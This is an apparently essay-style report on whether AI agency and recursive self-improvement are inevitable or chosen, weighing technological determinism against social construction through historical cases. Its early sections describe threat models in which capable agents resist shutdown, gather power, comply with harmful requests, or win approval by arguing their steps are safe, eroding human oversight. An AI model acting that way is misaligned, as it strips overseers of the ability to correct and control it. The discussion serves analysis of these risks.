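# Are Dangerous AI Properties Chosen or Inevitable? Determinism, Social Construction and Technological Momentum

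## What is being asked, and about which AI properties

Historians and sociologists of technology have long disagreed about how much control people have over the technologies they build. Some hold that a technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Others hold that social groups decide what form it takes, and still others that people have wide choice when a technology is young but less as it grows. The same dispute now arises over properties of AI that many researchers consider dangerous. Two that cause particular worry are agency, meaning that a system pursues goals through many steps with little supervision, and self-improvement, meaning that AI does the work of building better AI. The question is whether people give AI systems these properties through choices they could have made differently, or whether technical logic, accumulated investment and competition leave so little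 choice that the properties would arrive no matter who was in charge.

Both views can appear in one document. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, states that AI building its own successors is "not inevitable". It also concedes that a pause by one company alone would change who leads the field and accomplish much less than a joint one. These statements are compatible because they concern different decision-makers, and much confusion comes from not specifying the decision-maker.

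### How a trained model becomes an agent

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, describes the work in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, such as text and images, through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections when its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, for instance according to whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers choose the data and the rewards but don't write the model's behaviour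 line by line, so they have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

A language model trained this way takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory, and runs it in a loop. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model generates a step, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, so the next step can depend on it. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or a person intervenes. The same model can therefore answer questions in one product and make purchases on the open internet in another.

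### Agency

Agency is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. Its working description uses four characteristics that also appear in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). The system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world without a person in between (directness of impact), behaves as if built for a particular objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long stretch (long-term planning). A search engine that returns twenty articles for a literature review shows very little of these characteristics, while a system that receives only a topic, decides what to read, drafts the review and posts it online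 shows a good deal of all four.

A system can have some of these marks without the others. For example, a developer can let a system plan at length and still require a person to approve every action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. On their account, limiting what a system can do can lower its agency without making it less intelligent.

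Their case for fearing agency is that nobody knows how to state a goal so completely that a system can't satisfy the wording and miss the intention. Training may also instil a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations that it covered. And almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so a capable enough agent may resist shutdown and gather power without malice. A system that only answers questions can be just as wrong, but a person still has to act on the answer. Human extinction, the most extreme outcome of this argument, is a forecast, but a smaller harm is already visible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. People can also lose control without the machine resisting. *Assessing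 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a "passive" route, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or face competitive pressure.

### Two grades of self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. It is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware can form the loop together, so the term covers more than a program rewriting its own code.

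Companies use the term loosely. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into the making of better models and others only to a fully autonomous process, as the Associated Press found in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Two grades need separate names:

- **Partial self-improvement:** AI systems do much of the work of AI research and engineering while people set directions and judge results.
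- **Full recursive self-improvement:** an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people, and the successor does the same.

Only the partial grade exists so far. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development. The Associated Press explained that "led" meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

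The border between partial and full self-improvement is blurred. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a case where AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve the proposed steps, which people still do. This counts as partial as long as the approval involves judgement. Conitzer worries that the approvers will stop understanding what they approve and let it through because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk" and seldom goes against the label. Once approval works this way, the process is effectively full self-improvement, although no one decided to make that change. The research group Epoch AI uses a finer scale, splitting a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

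People fear the full grade mostly because they could lose oversight. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare faults in today's models would compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Speed makes this worse, because human checking cannot keep up. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, argues that self-improvement is a threat only when human control is missing and agents go astray. The partial grade carries risk too. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that AI research could speed up a great deal before anyone automates it fully. All of this is uncertain, and Conitzer allows that the process might stall and leave somewhat better AI of the familiar kind.

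### What "contingent" means

Whether a property was "inevitable" depends on who was deciding, when, and how long a delay counts as avoiding it. In this report, a property is contingent for a given decision-maker, time and length of delay if the decision-maker could really have made a different choice at that time that would have prevented the property, changed its form, or delayed its arrival by at least that long.

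For arrival dates one can write this down. Let *T* be the date on which the property in fact appears, and *T\** the date on which it would have appeared had decision-maker *D* chosen otherwise at time *t*. The arrival is contingent for *D* at *t*, by a delay *d*, if

*T\** − *T* ≥ *d*.

If the property would never have appeared, *T\** is infinite and the condition holds for every *d*. Suppose a company can ship a new kind of agent in March, and a rival will ship the same thing in May whatever the company does. If the company holds back, the agent arrives two months later, so its arrival is contingent for that company by one month but not by one year. A choice available in 2020 may no longer be available in 2026, so the definition has to include *t*.

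A property "appears" when some system at or near the frontier has it. A company can nearly always keep a property out of its own product, but that by itself shows little about the field. Nobody observes *T\**, so one has to estimate it from indirect signs, such as how close the rivals were, whether several teams reached the same design independently, and what happened when someone did hold off.

People who argue about inevitability tend to confuse three claims: that a property will appear at all, that it will appear at a certain time, and that it will take a certain form. AI-written code illustrates the difference. Its appearance was probably inevitable, because models that learn from text will also learn from program text, several companies were building coding tools, and it is hard to name anyone whose refusal would have prevented it for good. The timing was less fixed. Claude wrote a low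 single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026. If Anthropic had held the tool back for a year, this increase would plausibly have come later at the company. The form was not fixed either. Engineers had been copying snippets from a chatbot and pasting them in by hand, and a developer could have kept to that arrangement, but Anthropic built a system that runs code itself.

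The argument that "someone would have built it eventually" therefore supports only the claim that the property would appear at some point. It is a poor excuse for a decision about timing, particularly if safety research needs more time.

### Three ways in

People can deliberately design a property into an AI system. Agency has largely arisen this way. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on building systems that act and plan across almost every task humans can perform, and the only purpose of scaffolding is to make systems more agentic. Some people might also deliberately give a system a drive to preserve itself, because they want a more human-like companion or would welcome machines as humanity's successors.

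A property can also spread by selection, without anyone intending the overall result. Developers try many variants, buyers pay for some of them, and rivals copy the ones that sell. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours AI that is more agentic and autonomous, and so more dangerous.

It can also arise as a by-product of training for something else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which began to backtrack and check their own work during reinforcement learning without being explicitly told to do either. These habits help a system carry out a long plan, though they aren't agency themselves. The argument about resisting shutdown is also about a by-product, since that behaviour can appear without any engineer wanting it.

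The routes overlap in practice, since keeping an accidental by-product becomes a choice once a developer notices it. But they differ in what a developer must do to refuse a property. An engineer can leave out a component that the design calls for, but if buyers reward that component, they will switch to another product. A by-product may have no component to leave out, so refusing it means changing the training, or testing for the property and not using the model that has it. Even Bengio and colleagues, who propose a deliberately non-agentic "Scientist AI", devote part of their design to keeping agency from emerging in it by accident.

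### Who can decline, and what declining is

Four kinds of decision-maker recur in the debate. An engineer can refuse a task or resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 in protest at what he saw as a race to self-improving AI. A company can keep a feature out of its models. All the frontier companies can do so together if they can agree and check on one another. A state can bind every company on its territory, but it competes with other states much as a company competes with its rivals.

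Declining a feature means not building it, not releasing it, limiting it or delaying it when one could do otherwise. A company without the chips to train a large model has therefore not declined to train one. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) urge developers to be ready to refuse releases as models approach the companies' own risk thresholds. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting a system by confining it to one field of knowledge, restricting its actions, reducing how far ahead it can plan, or having a second AI screen what it proposes to do.

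A developer that chooses not to build an agent does not always prevent others from making one with its model. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. To prevent this, the developer would also have to control how others use the model.

With graded properties, there may also be no clear moment at which to refuse, because each new task handed to AI looks like the one before. Conitzer observes that whether there is a sharp decision about self-improvement is partly up to people, who could create one by defining a clear red line. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, finds that there are not yet agreed signals even for when self-improving behaviour should prompt closer monitoring.

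### What hangs on the answer

Whether a dangerous property was chosen or inevitable matters first for assigning responsibility. If one company's refusal would have delayed the property by several years, that company is responsible for much of what follows. If a rival would have shipped the same thing within weeks, the company made little difference, but it still took part, and many people would blame it for that alone. The case is harder when five companies could have prevented the harm by refusing together, but no single refusal would have changed anything. The property is then contingent on what the group does but not on what any one company does, and it seems inadequate either to blame or to excuse each company individually.

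The answer also affects how people should try to prevent harm. Persuading designers makes sense for properties that they put in and could leave out. If buyers and competition reward a property, laws or agreements have to change those rewards. Properties that arise as by-products require research on training and tests before release. If a property will arrive whatever anyone does, the useful work is to slow it, shape it and prepare for it, for example by repairing vulnerable software first. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that self-improvement should be so central to fears of catastrophe, and warns that focusing on a minor path could lead people to overlook the major ones. Misjudging whether a property is a choice can misdirect effort in the same way, as when campaigners press one company to refuse what its rivals are about to release, or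 when governments prepare to live with something that a developer could have left out.

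## Technological determinism and the argument that AI's course is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society largely adapts to it. This view combines two claims, and a person can hold either without the other. The first is that technology follows a course nobody chooses. The second is that the machines people use shape how they work, fight and govern. Someone might believe that the atomic bomb remade world politics and also that the United States could have decided not to build it. Only the first claim matters for whether people had a choice about agency or self-improvement in AI, because AI agents could transform every office in the world even if nobody had to build them.

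The historian Cyrus Mody finds little agreement about what technological determinism is, and describes views ranging from strong to weak. In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three senses, which The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book containing his essay, lists as normative, nomological and unintended consequence. In the normative sense, technology escapes control because a society judges everything by efficiency and has stopped applying its other standards. In the unintended consequence sense, inventions merely have effects nobody foresaw. In the nomological, or law-like, sense, only one future can follow from the present state of technology and the laws of nature, whatever people want. Bimber argued that only the nomological sense deserves the name, since a society can change its standards, and failing to foresee an effect is different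 from being unable to prevent it. He also thought that a theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible.

People distinguish "hard" determinism, which gives human choice no role, from "soft" determinism, which treats technology as one powerful cause among several. The version now common in AI combines the two, treating the outcome as fixed but allowing people a fair amount of influence over when it arrives.

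### Heilbroner's single avenue

The classic statement of technological determinism is *Do Machines Make History?* by the economist Heilbroner (1967). He believed technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", on which the steam-mill comes after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Second, most advances are small steps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or fifty years.

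He explained the sequence by two constraints. People can't build what they don't understand or what their industry can't make. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. An engine that did useful work needed large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy. Making them required a metal-working industry, which in turn required a great deal of accumulated capital. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting the piston to fit.

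Heilbroner said this made the idea plausible but did not prove it. He also accepted that society influences where technology advances. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but it did not become established in either country because governments and buyers showed little interest. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He concluded that determinism is a problem of one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which markets drive technical change and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary.

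Heilbroner later put more weight on capitalism. *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026), part of a series on technological contingency and AI, quotes a later chapter in which he wrote of an "economic force field". Under capitalism, the search for profit pushes technical change along a path that a historian can describe, while in ancient China or Rome the change looks more accidental. This revised view retreats a long way from the idea of a single path for all societies, since it makes the fixed course a feature of market economies and not of technology as such. It offers little reassurance about AI, because frontier developers work under the same pressure for profit, but it implies that different economic institutions could produce a different course. Many historians have moved further from determinism than Heilbroner did. According to the publisher's summary of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith,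 1994), the collection that includes Bimber's essay, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products, open to democratic control.

### The argument from Mechanize

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest recent version of this argument. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which a dam can delay but not keep from the valley floor. It claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

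1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so people discover the order of invention and do not design it.
2. Once the prerequisites exist the invention soon follows, because independent inventors so often reach it at the same time.
3. Civilisations that never met developed the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Bans fail when a technology gives large and quick advantages that nothing else can supply.
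5. AI that replaces workers outright would give such advantages, so someone will build it.

Barnett and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". An interest doesn't make an argument false, but a reader considering such a job will find it convenient to hear that refusing changes nothing. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, Drago (2025) objects that people who really thought an outcome inevitable would not need to recruit for it. (Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded another AI company and urges engineers to build tools that assist workers.) The objection is weaker than it looks, because Barnett and colleagues never say that the date is fixed. They think full automation would be a very good thing and want it sooner. But then engineers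 can change the date by choosing where to work, and anyone who fears full automation can try to delay it.

### Prerequisites give only the earliest date

The first premise is hard to dispute. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, writing in Asterisk, has mapped more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections between them, and finds that inventions always descend from something earlier. But if neither of two inventions depends on the other, either can come first. Drago argues that people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows, and could likewise develop defences against cyberattack before new means of attack.

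Nor does dependence say how soon an invention will come. Let *E* be the date on which the last prerequisite is in place, and *T* the date on which the technology appears. Dependence guarantees that

*T* ≥ *E*,

and a fixed course requires in addition that *T* − *E* is short. Sometimes it is very long. The hourglass works on much the same principle as the water clock, which the Egyptians had at least 3,500 years ago, and it needs blown glass, which is about 2,000 years old. Yet the earliest evidence of one that Asterisk gives is an Italian painting of 1338, by which time Europe already had mechanical clocks. People could have made hourglasses for some thirteen centuries before anyone seems to have done so.

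A determinist can answer that no industry was looking for the hourglass, whereas thousands of well-paid people are now looking for the next improvement in AI. This answer seems largely right for AI. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. But the answer doesn't explain why the prerequisites were in place by 2020. Drago points out that Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when secrecy would probably have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars pledged by donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but the quick use of the prerequisites isn't evidence that they had to arrive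 when they did.

### How much simultaneous discovery proves

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Potter (2025) recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled several lists into 1,546 cases and found the inventors more or less interchangeable. Merton called independent multiple discovery the dominant pattern in science, and discoveries made only once the exceptions that need explaining.

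Lists of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten during a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, gives 2.9%. The rate is far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, against roughly 6.3 million patents, or about 0.02%.

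Suppose, then, that an idea has a probability *p* of turning up elsewhere in any given year. The probability that nobody else has published it after *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2 to 3% and *n* at 20, this comes to between 54% and 67%. So if the only person working on a typical idea drops it, probably nobody will have picked it up 20 years later.

Determinists have two good answers. First, Merton argued that most single discoveries would have been made by others too, had those others not stopped once the first result was out. As the historian John Hedley Brooke reports the argument, scientists worry so much about priority because they know that others are close behind. The measured rates of independent discovery would then be too low. Second, the calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy finds independent discovery relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will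 be big. The AI industry regards agents and automated research as big ideas, so low average rates are poor grounds for thinking that developers would have overlooked either one.

A more serious difficulty is that the inventors in these stories were not as independent as the argument requires. Neither Hall nor Héroult knew of the other's work, but they had learned the same chemistry and could sell to the same kinds of buyer. *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (Mokyr 2001) argues that the useful question is whether other cultures would have made light bulbs if the West had never discovered electricity, rather than whether the world would have had them without Edison, which is the question that lists of multiples address. Mokyr thinks other cultures would not have made them. On this account, chance affects whether the background knowledge arises at all, whether anyone turns it into a technique, and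 whether a society adopts the technique.

There is some evidence on what happens when scientists stop sharing their work. During the First World War, scientific journals took more than a year to reach the enemy side, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. According to research that Clancy describes, the titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike each year. Soviet and American mathematics were separated for longer during the Cold War. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

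A determinist can reply that AI developers do share an unusually similar background. They read the same papers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and train on similar chips, so whatever one leaves out, another will soon try. This is probably true, and it makes any single developer easy to replace. But cases of simultaneous invention are evidence about what one inventor can prevent, and they reveal little about what all of them could prevent together. Gray's filing shows that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but it doesn't show what would have happened if both men had refused to develop it or a government had obstructed them both.

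### Which civilisations, and how coarse a description

To rule out shared background as an explanation, Barnett and colleagues compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and a king. If the comparison holds up, it is better evidence for determinism than any case of two nineteenth-century inventors arriving at the same invention.

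Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that civilisations developed independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but made no carts, even though they had good roads, including a raised Maya causeway more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they lacked animals to pull a cart, but Drago answers that a person can push a wheelbarrow. A determinist might reasonably reply that terrain and animals changed what was efficient, though this makes "the efficient solution" depend on local circumstances. Replying that carts reached Mexico in the end doesn't work, because the Spanish brought them, and spread by conquest is different from independent invention.

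Maas asks which societies count as evidence in this argument. Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America, managed without writing. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade and a script, but was much more egalitarian than the early states of its time. Excluding such cases as not proper technological civilisations makes the argument circular if a civilisation is defined as a society with writing, kings and stone monuments, since those are the features on which all civilisations are said to have converged. The surviving record may also make societies look more alike than they were, because stone lasts longer than wood. In the second century, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers several hundred feet tall at Peshawar, but lightning burned them down.

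Maas thinks the best criterion for excluding the awkward cases is whether a society's technology led towards the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about what caused that revolution. The candidates include cheap coal, dense population, printing and a culture of improvement, and each would make a different set of earlier technologies matter. A determinist could instead adopt Heilbroner's later position that without a capitalist market there was no strong pressure to converge. But then neither differences nor similarities between premodern societies would prove anything, and the determinist would have to exclude the Aztecs and the Spanish as well as Cahokia.

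Barnett and colleagues do not say how different two technological histories would have to be before they stopped being "roughly the same", so it is hard to know what would refute them. Convergence is easy to find when the description is broad. Clay tablets in Mesopotamia and bark paper in Mesoamerica both count as writing, but they differ in materials, script and use. It is very likely true that societies will have some means of recording information, but this is of little use to anyone making a decision, and the history is against the stronger claim that they will have the same means. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, argues more carefully that major technological paradigms probably show up eventually by one route or another, while people can have a large influence on timing, sequence and details. For a dangerous property, timing and details may be most of what matters.

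### When bans fail

The argument depends most on its premise about bans. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have held back nuclear power, which has substitutes, and they set human cloning aside because its advantages would take decades to appear. They say people can't give up a technology with quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, though "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". In the notation of the previous section, they claim that *T\** − *T* is always finite for such a technology, but not that it is small.

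Drago considers this thesis narrower than the one the essay opens with, and untestable, because a technology's advantage is called decisive if people built it and not decisive if they held it back. The objection is fair if the advantage is judged only after the outcome is known. A determinist can answer it by rating the advantage beforehand, using what developers, buyers and generals expected at the time, and then checking whether the restraint lasted. Tested this way, the premise is a respectable hypothesis and the most useful part of the essay.

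Whether a substitute exists is also partly up to people. Renewable energy could not compete with coal and oil for a long time, and governments and investors paid for it until it could. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that assist workers becoming good enough to compete with systems that replace them. The obvious reply is that renewables took decades of subsidy and that electricity is the same product whatever generates it. An assistant that still needs a person is a different product from a system that doesn't, and a buyer who wants to save the wages will notice. (Whether agents do beat tools is a matter for the section on how agency entered AI.)

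A separate objection is that the capacity to coordinate can itself change. Britain could not keep its textile machinery from smugglers in the early nineteenth century, but that failure reflected the customs service and diplomacy of the time as well as the machinery. States have since learned to inspect one another's weapons and to trace specialised goods across borders. An argument from past failures assumes that humanity's ability to act together is constant. Heilbroner instead expected determinism to remain a live problem only until people built far more public control over technology than existed in 1967. The determinist's best answer is that institutions grow over decades while AI is improving over months, and that the states that would have to cooperate are also competing. That is a strong reason to doubt that coordination will come in time, but it doesn't show that coordination must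 come too late.

### From whole technologies to their properties

Even if determinists are right that advanced AI was bound to appear, it does not follow that such AI had to pursue goals over many steps or build its successors. The determinists' examples are nearly all whole technologies, such as the telephone, the jet engine and writing, and the same technology can exist with different properties.

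Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus separately evolved the camera-type eye, with a lens, an iris and a retina. But in the vertebrate eye the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in the octopus they run behind it and leave none. The example therefore also shows, though Barnett and colleagues did not intend it to, that a general design can converge without a particular defect converging too. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that invention is orderly, but they are equally a sign that people who want a given function often have many forms to choose from.

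Sometimes the details do converge. Hall and Héroult found the same solvent as well as the same general idea, presumably because few other solvents would have worked. So a property can be unavoidable if the function physically requires it, or become hard to avoid if versions with it outcompete versions without it. Agency looks like the second kind, since a model can be highly capable and still only answer questions. When Barnett and colleagues argue that autonomous systems will win, they appeal to cost and scale, not to a lack of alternatives. Partial self-improvement is closer to a physical requirement, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, and it would be difficult to build a model that programs well in general but can't help with that. Full self-improvement also requires people to stop setting directions and judging results, and nothing about programming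 makes that necessary.

The order of invention, the simultaneous discoveries and the example of the Aztecs therefore give very little support to the claim that properties such as agency are inevitable. The remaining argument is about competition, and it depends on how large the advantage is and how closely rivals follow.

### What determinism predicts about declining a feature

If determinism is right, when a property is technically feasible and gives its adopters a large, quick advantage with no good substitute, one developer's refusal should delay it at the frontier by no more than about the time the next rival takes to catch up. Developers with different owners, countries and stated values should end up with the same property. A joint refusal might last longer but should break down once the advantage becomes plain. Any features that people do decline for long should have a close substitute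 or a slow reward.

The strongest evidence against determinism would be several developers leaving out a property that they could build and had said beforehand they expected to benefit from quickly. The property would also have to stay missing from frontier systems for many times longer than the gap between rivals. If rivals are months apart, an absence of five years would be hard for a determinist to explain. A feature that nobody could build, or that nobody much wanted, would not count. It would also be evidence against determinism if groups of developers, cut off from one another, solved the same problem in lastingly different ways and did equally well.

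Quick failures of restraint are harder to interpret. If a company holds a feature back and a rival ships it within weeks, that fits determinism, but it fits equally well with ordinary competition, which laws and agreements can change. Belief in determinism can produce the same result. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". If every developer is convinced that the others will release a feature, none of them will hold it back, even if all of them would have preferred to leave it out.

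## The social construction of technology and the argument that it could be otherwise

Social construction of technology is the view that social groups determine what form a technology takes through their interests and interpretations. When a determinist says a machine succeeded because it was the efficient solution, a social constructivist asks who decided what counted as efficient and whether another group would have decided differently. If this view is right, AI systems have properties such as agency because particular people wanted those properties and were in a position to get them.

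In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) apply a rule from the sociology of science to machines. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For example, physicists accepted X-rays and rejected N-rays, a supposed radiation that turned out not to exist. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist may not explain the acceptance by nature and the rejection by prejudice. Similarly, Pinch and Bijker argue that "it worked better" can't explain why a design won, because people first had to agree on what working better meant.

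### The bicycle

Their best-known example is the bicycle. The analysis begins with the relevant social groups, which an investigator finds by looking for people who talk about the machine in the same way. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists". The anti-cyclists count as a relevant group because they too attached a meaning to the machine.

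These groups saw the same bicycle differently and so wanted different changes to it. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, but it also seated the rider so high that a stone in the road could cause a bad fall. Young athletic men liked a fast machine that took nerve and skill, so they wanted an even larger wheel, while people who thought the machine unsafe wanted a smaller one.

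Closure is the end of such a dispute, and it can happen without anyone solving the original problem. *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes two ways it happened with the bicycle. In rhetorical closure, people declare the problem fixed, as advertisers did when they promoted improved safety features. The other way is to redefine the problem. John Dunlop thought the air tyre was the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it. It was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't care about vibration. The racers accepted it when it turned out to make bicycles faster.

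The last step is stabilisation. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, considers a design stable once the various groups' problems with it are gone and everyone takes its features for granted. The safety bicycle, with its low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres, took nineteen years to reach that point. People can still rethink a stable design, as riders did when they wanted to go down mountains and began to build a different kind of bicycle.

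A determinist could fairly reply that air tyres were faster and that a chain drive let a small wheel go as fast as a large one, so physics seems to have decided the matter. Physics did settle which tyre was faster, but it didn't determine that tyres would be judged on speed, and racers had been unpersuaded when Dunlop offered the same tyre for comfort. The case is good evidence that a feature can succeed for a reason its inventor didn't have in mind. It is weaker evidence that cyclists might have ended up with a very different machine, because the safety bicycle eventually satisfied nearly all of the groups at once.

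### Missile accuracy

Weapons look like a harder case for the constructivist, because a rival may take advantage of anyone who settles for less capable ones. American ballistic missiles became steadily more accurate from 1945 onwards. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist MacKenzie argued that this trend was neither natural nor inevitable. He interviewed many of the people who designed the guidance systems and the officials who chose among them.

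Dietrich Schroeer's 1994 review for the American Physical Society summarises the findings. The US Air Force wanted missiles that could destroy military targets, which requires great accuracy, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT kept supplying it. The laboratory even had the guidance system for the MX missile before anyone had chosen that missile for development. The Navy, however, saw its submarine missiles as weapons against cities, for which accuracy matters much less, and it opposed improving accuracy. Radio, inertial, stellar and satellite guidance also competed with one another, as did several ways of suspending a gyroscope, and the force of a personality such as Draper's often decided the outcome.

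MacKenzie accepts that inertial guidance, once mature, improved continuously and predictably. He attributes this to "an institutionalized pattern" of small improvements with a self-fulfilling prophecy at its centre. Institutions expected accuracy to increase, so they funded the work that increased it.

Schroeer agrees that none of this was inevitable but thinks MacKenzie underrates the pull of an attractive technology. The Navy's guidance also improved. If a missile's miss distance grows in proportion to its range, doubling the range requires guidance twice as precise to keep the same accuracy, so the Navy needed better guidance as range increased. In 1990 it went beyond maintaining accuracy and deployed the Trident II, which was accurate enough to threaten hardened silos. The Navy's refusal to pursue high accuracy therefore looks like a long delay. In the terms used earlier, high accuracy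 in submarine missiles was contingent for some years, perhaps decades, but probably not for ever.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, concludes from such cases that whenever someone calls a technology the best, we should ask "Best for whom?" Buyers of supercomputers, for example, all wanted a fast machine, but weapons laboratories, code breakers and weather bureaus meant subtly different things by "fast". He also advises historians to suspend judgement on whether a winning design was intrinsically superior. This is a sensible rule for an investigator, but constructivists sometimes forget that suspending judgement does not show that the design wasn't superior.

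### What different groups mean by an agent

The same questions apply to AI. Companies that sell AI agents, and the businesses that buy them, see an agent as a product that finishes work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI may kill everyone, sees the same feature as a source of danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes MIRI's statement that goal-oriented behaviour "is economically useful" and that the leading companies are explicitly trying to achieve it. MIRI and the companies thus agree that developers are giving AI agency on purpose, though they interpret that agency differently.

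Some prominent Chinese scientists have a different kind of AI in mind. Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think that truly general AI needs a body and must interact with the physical world, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer. Such an agent would be closer to a robot than to a language model with a web browser.

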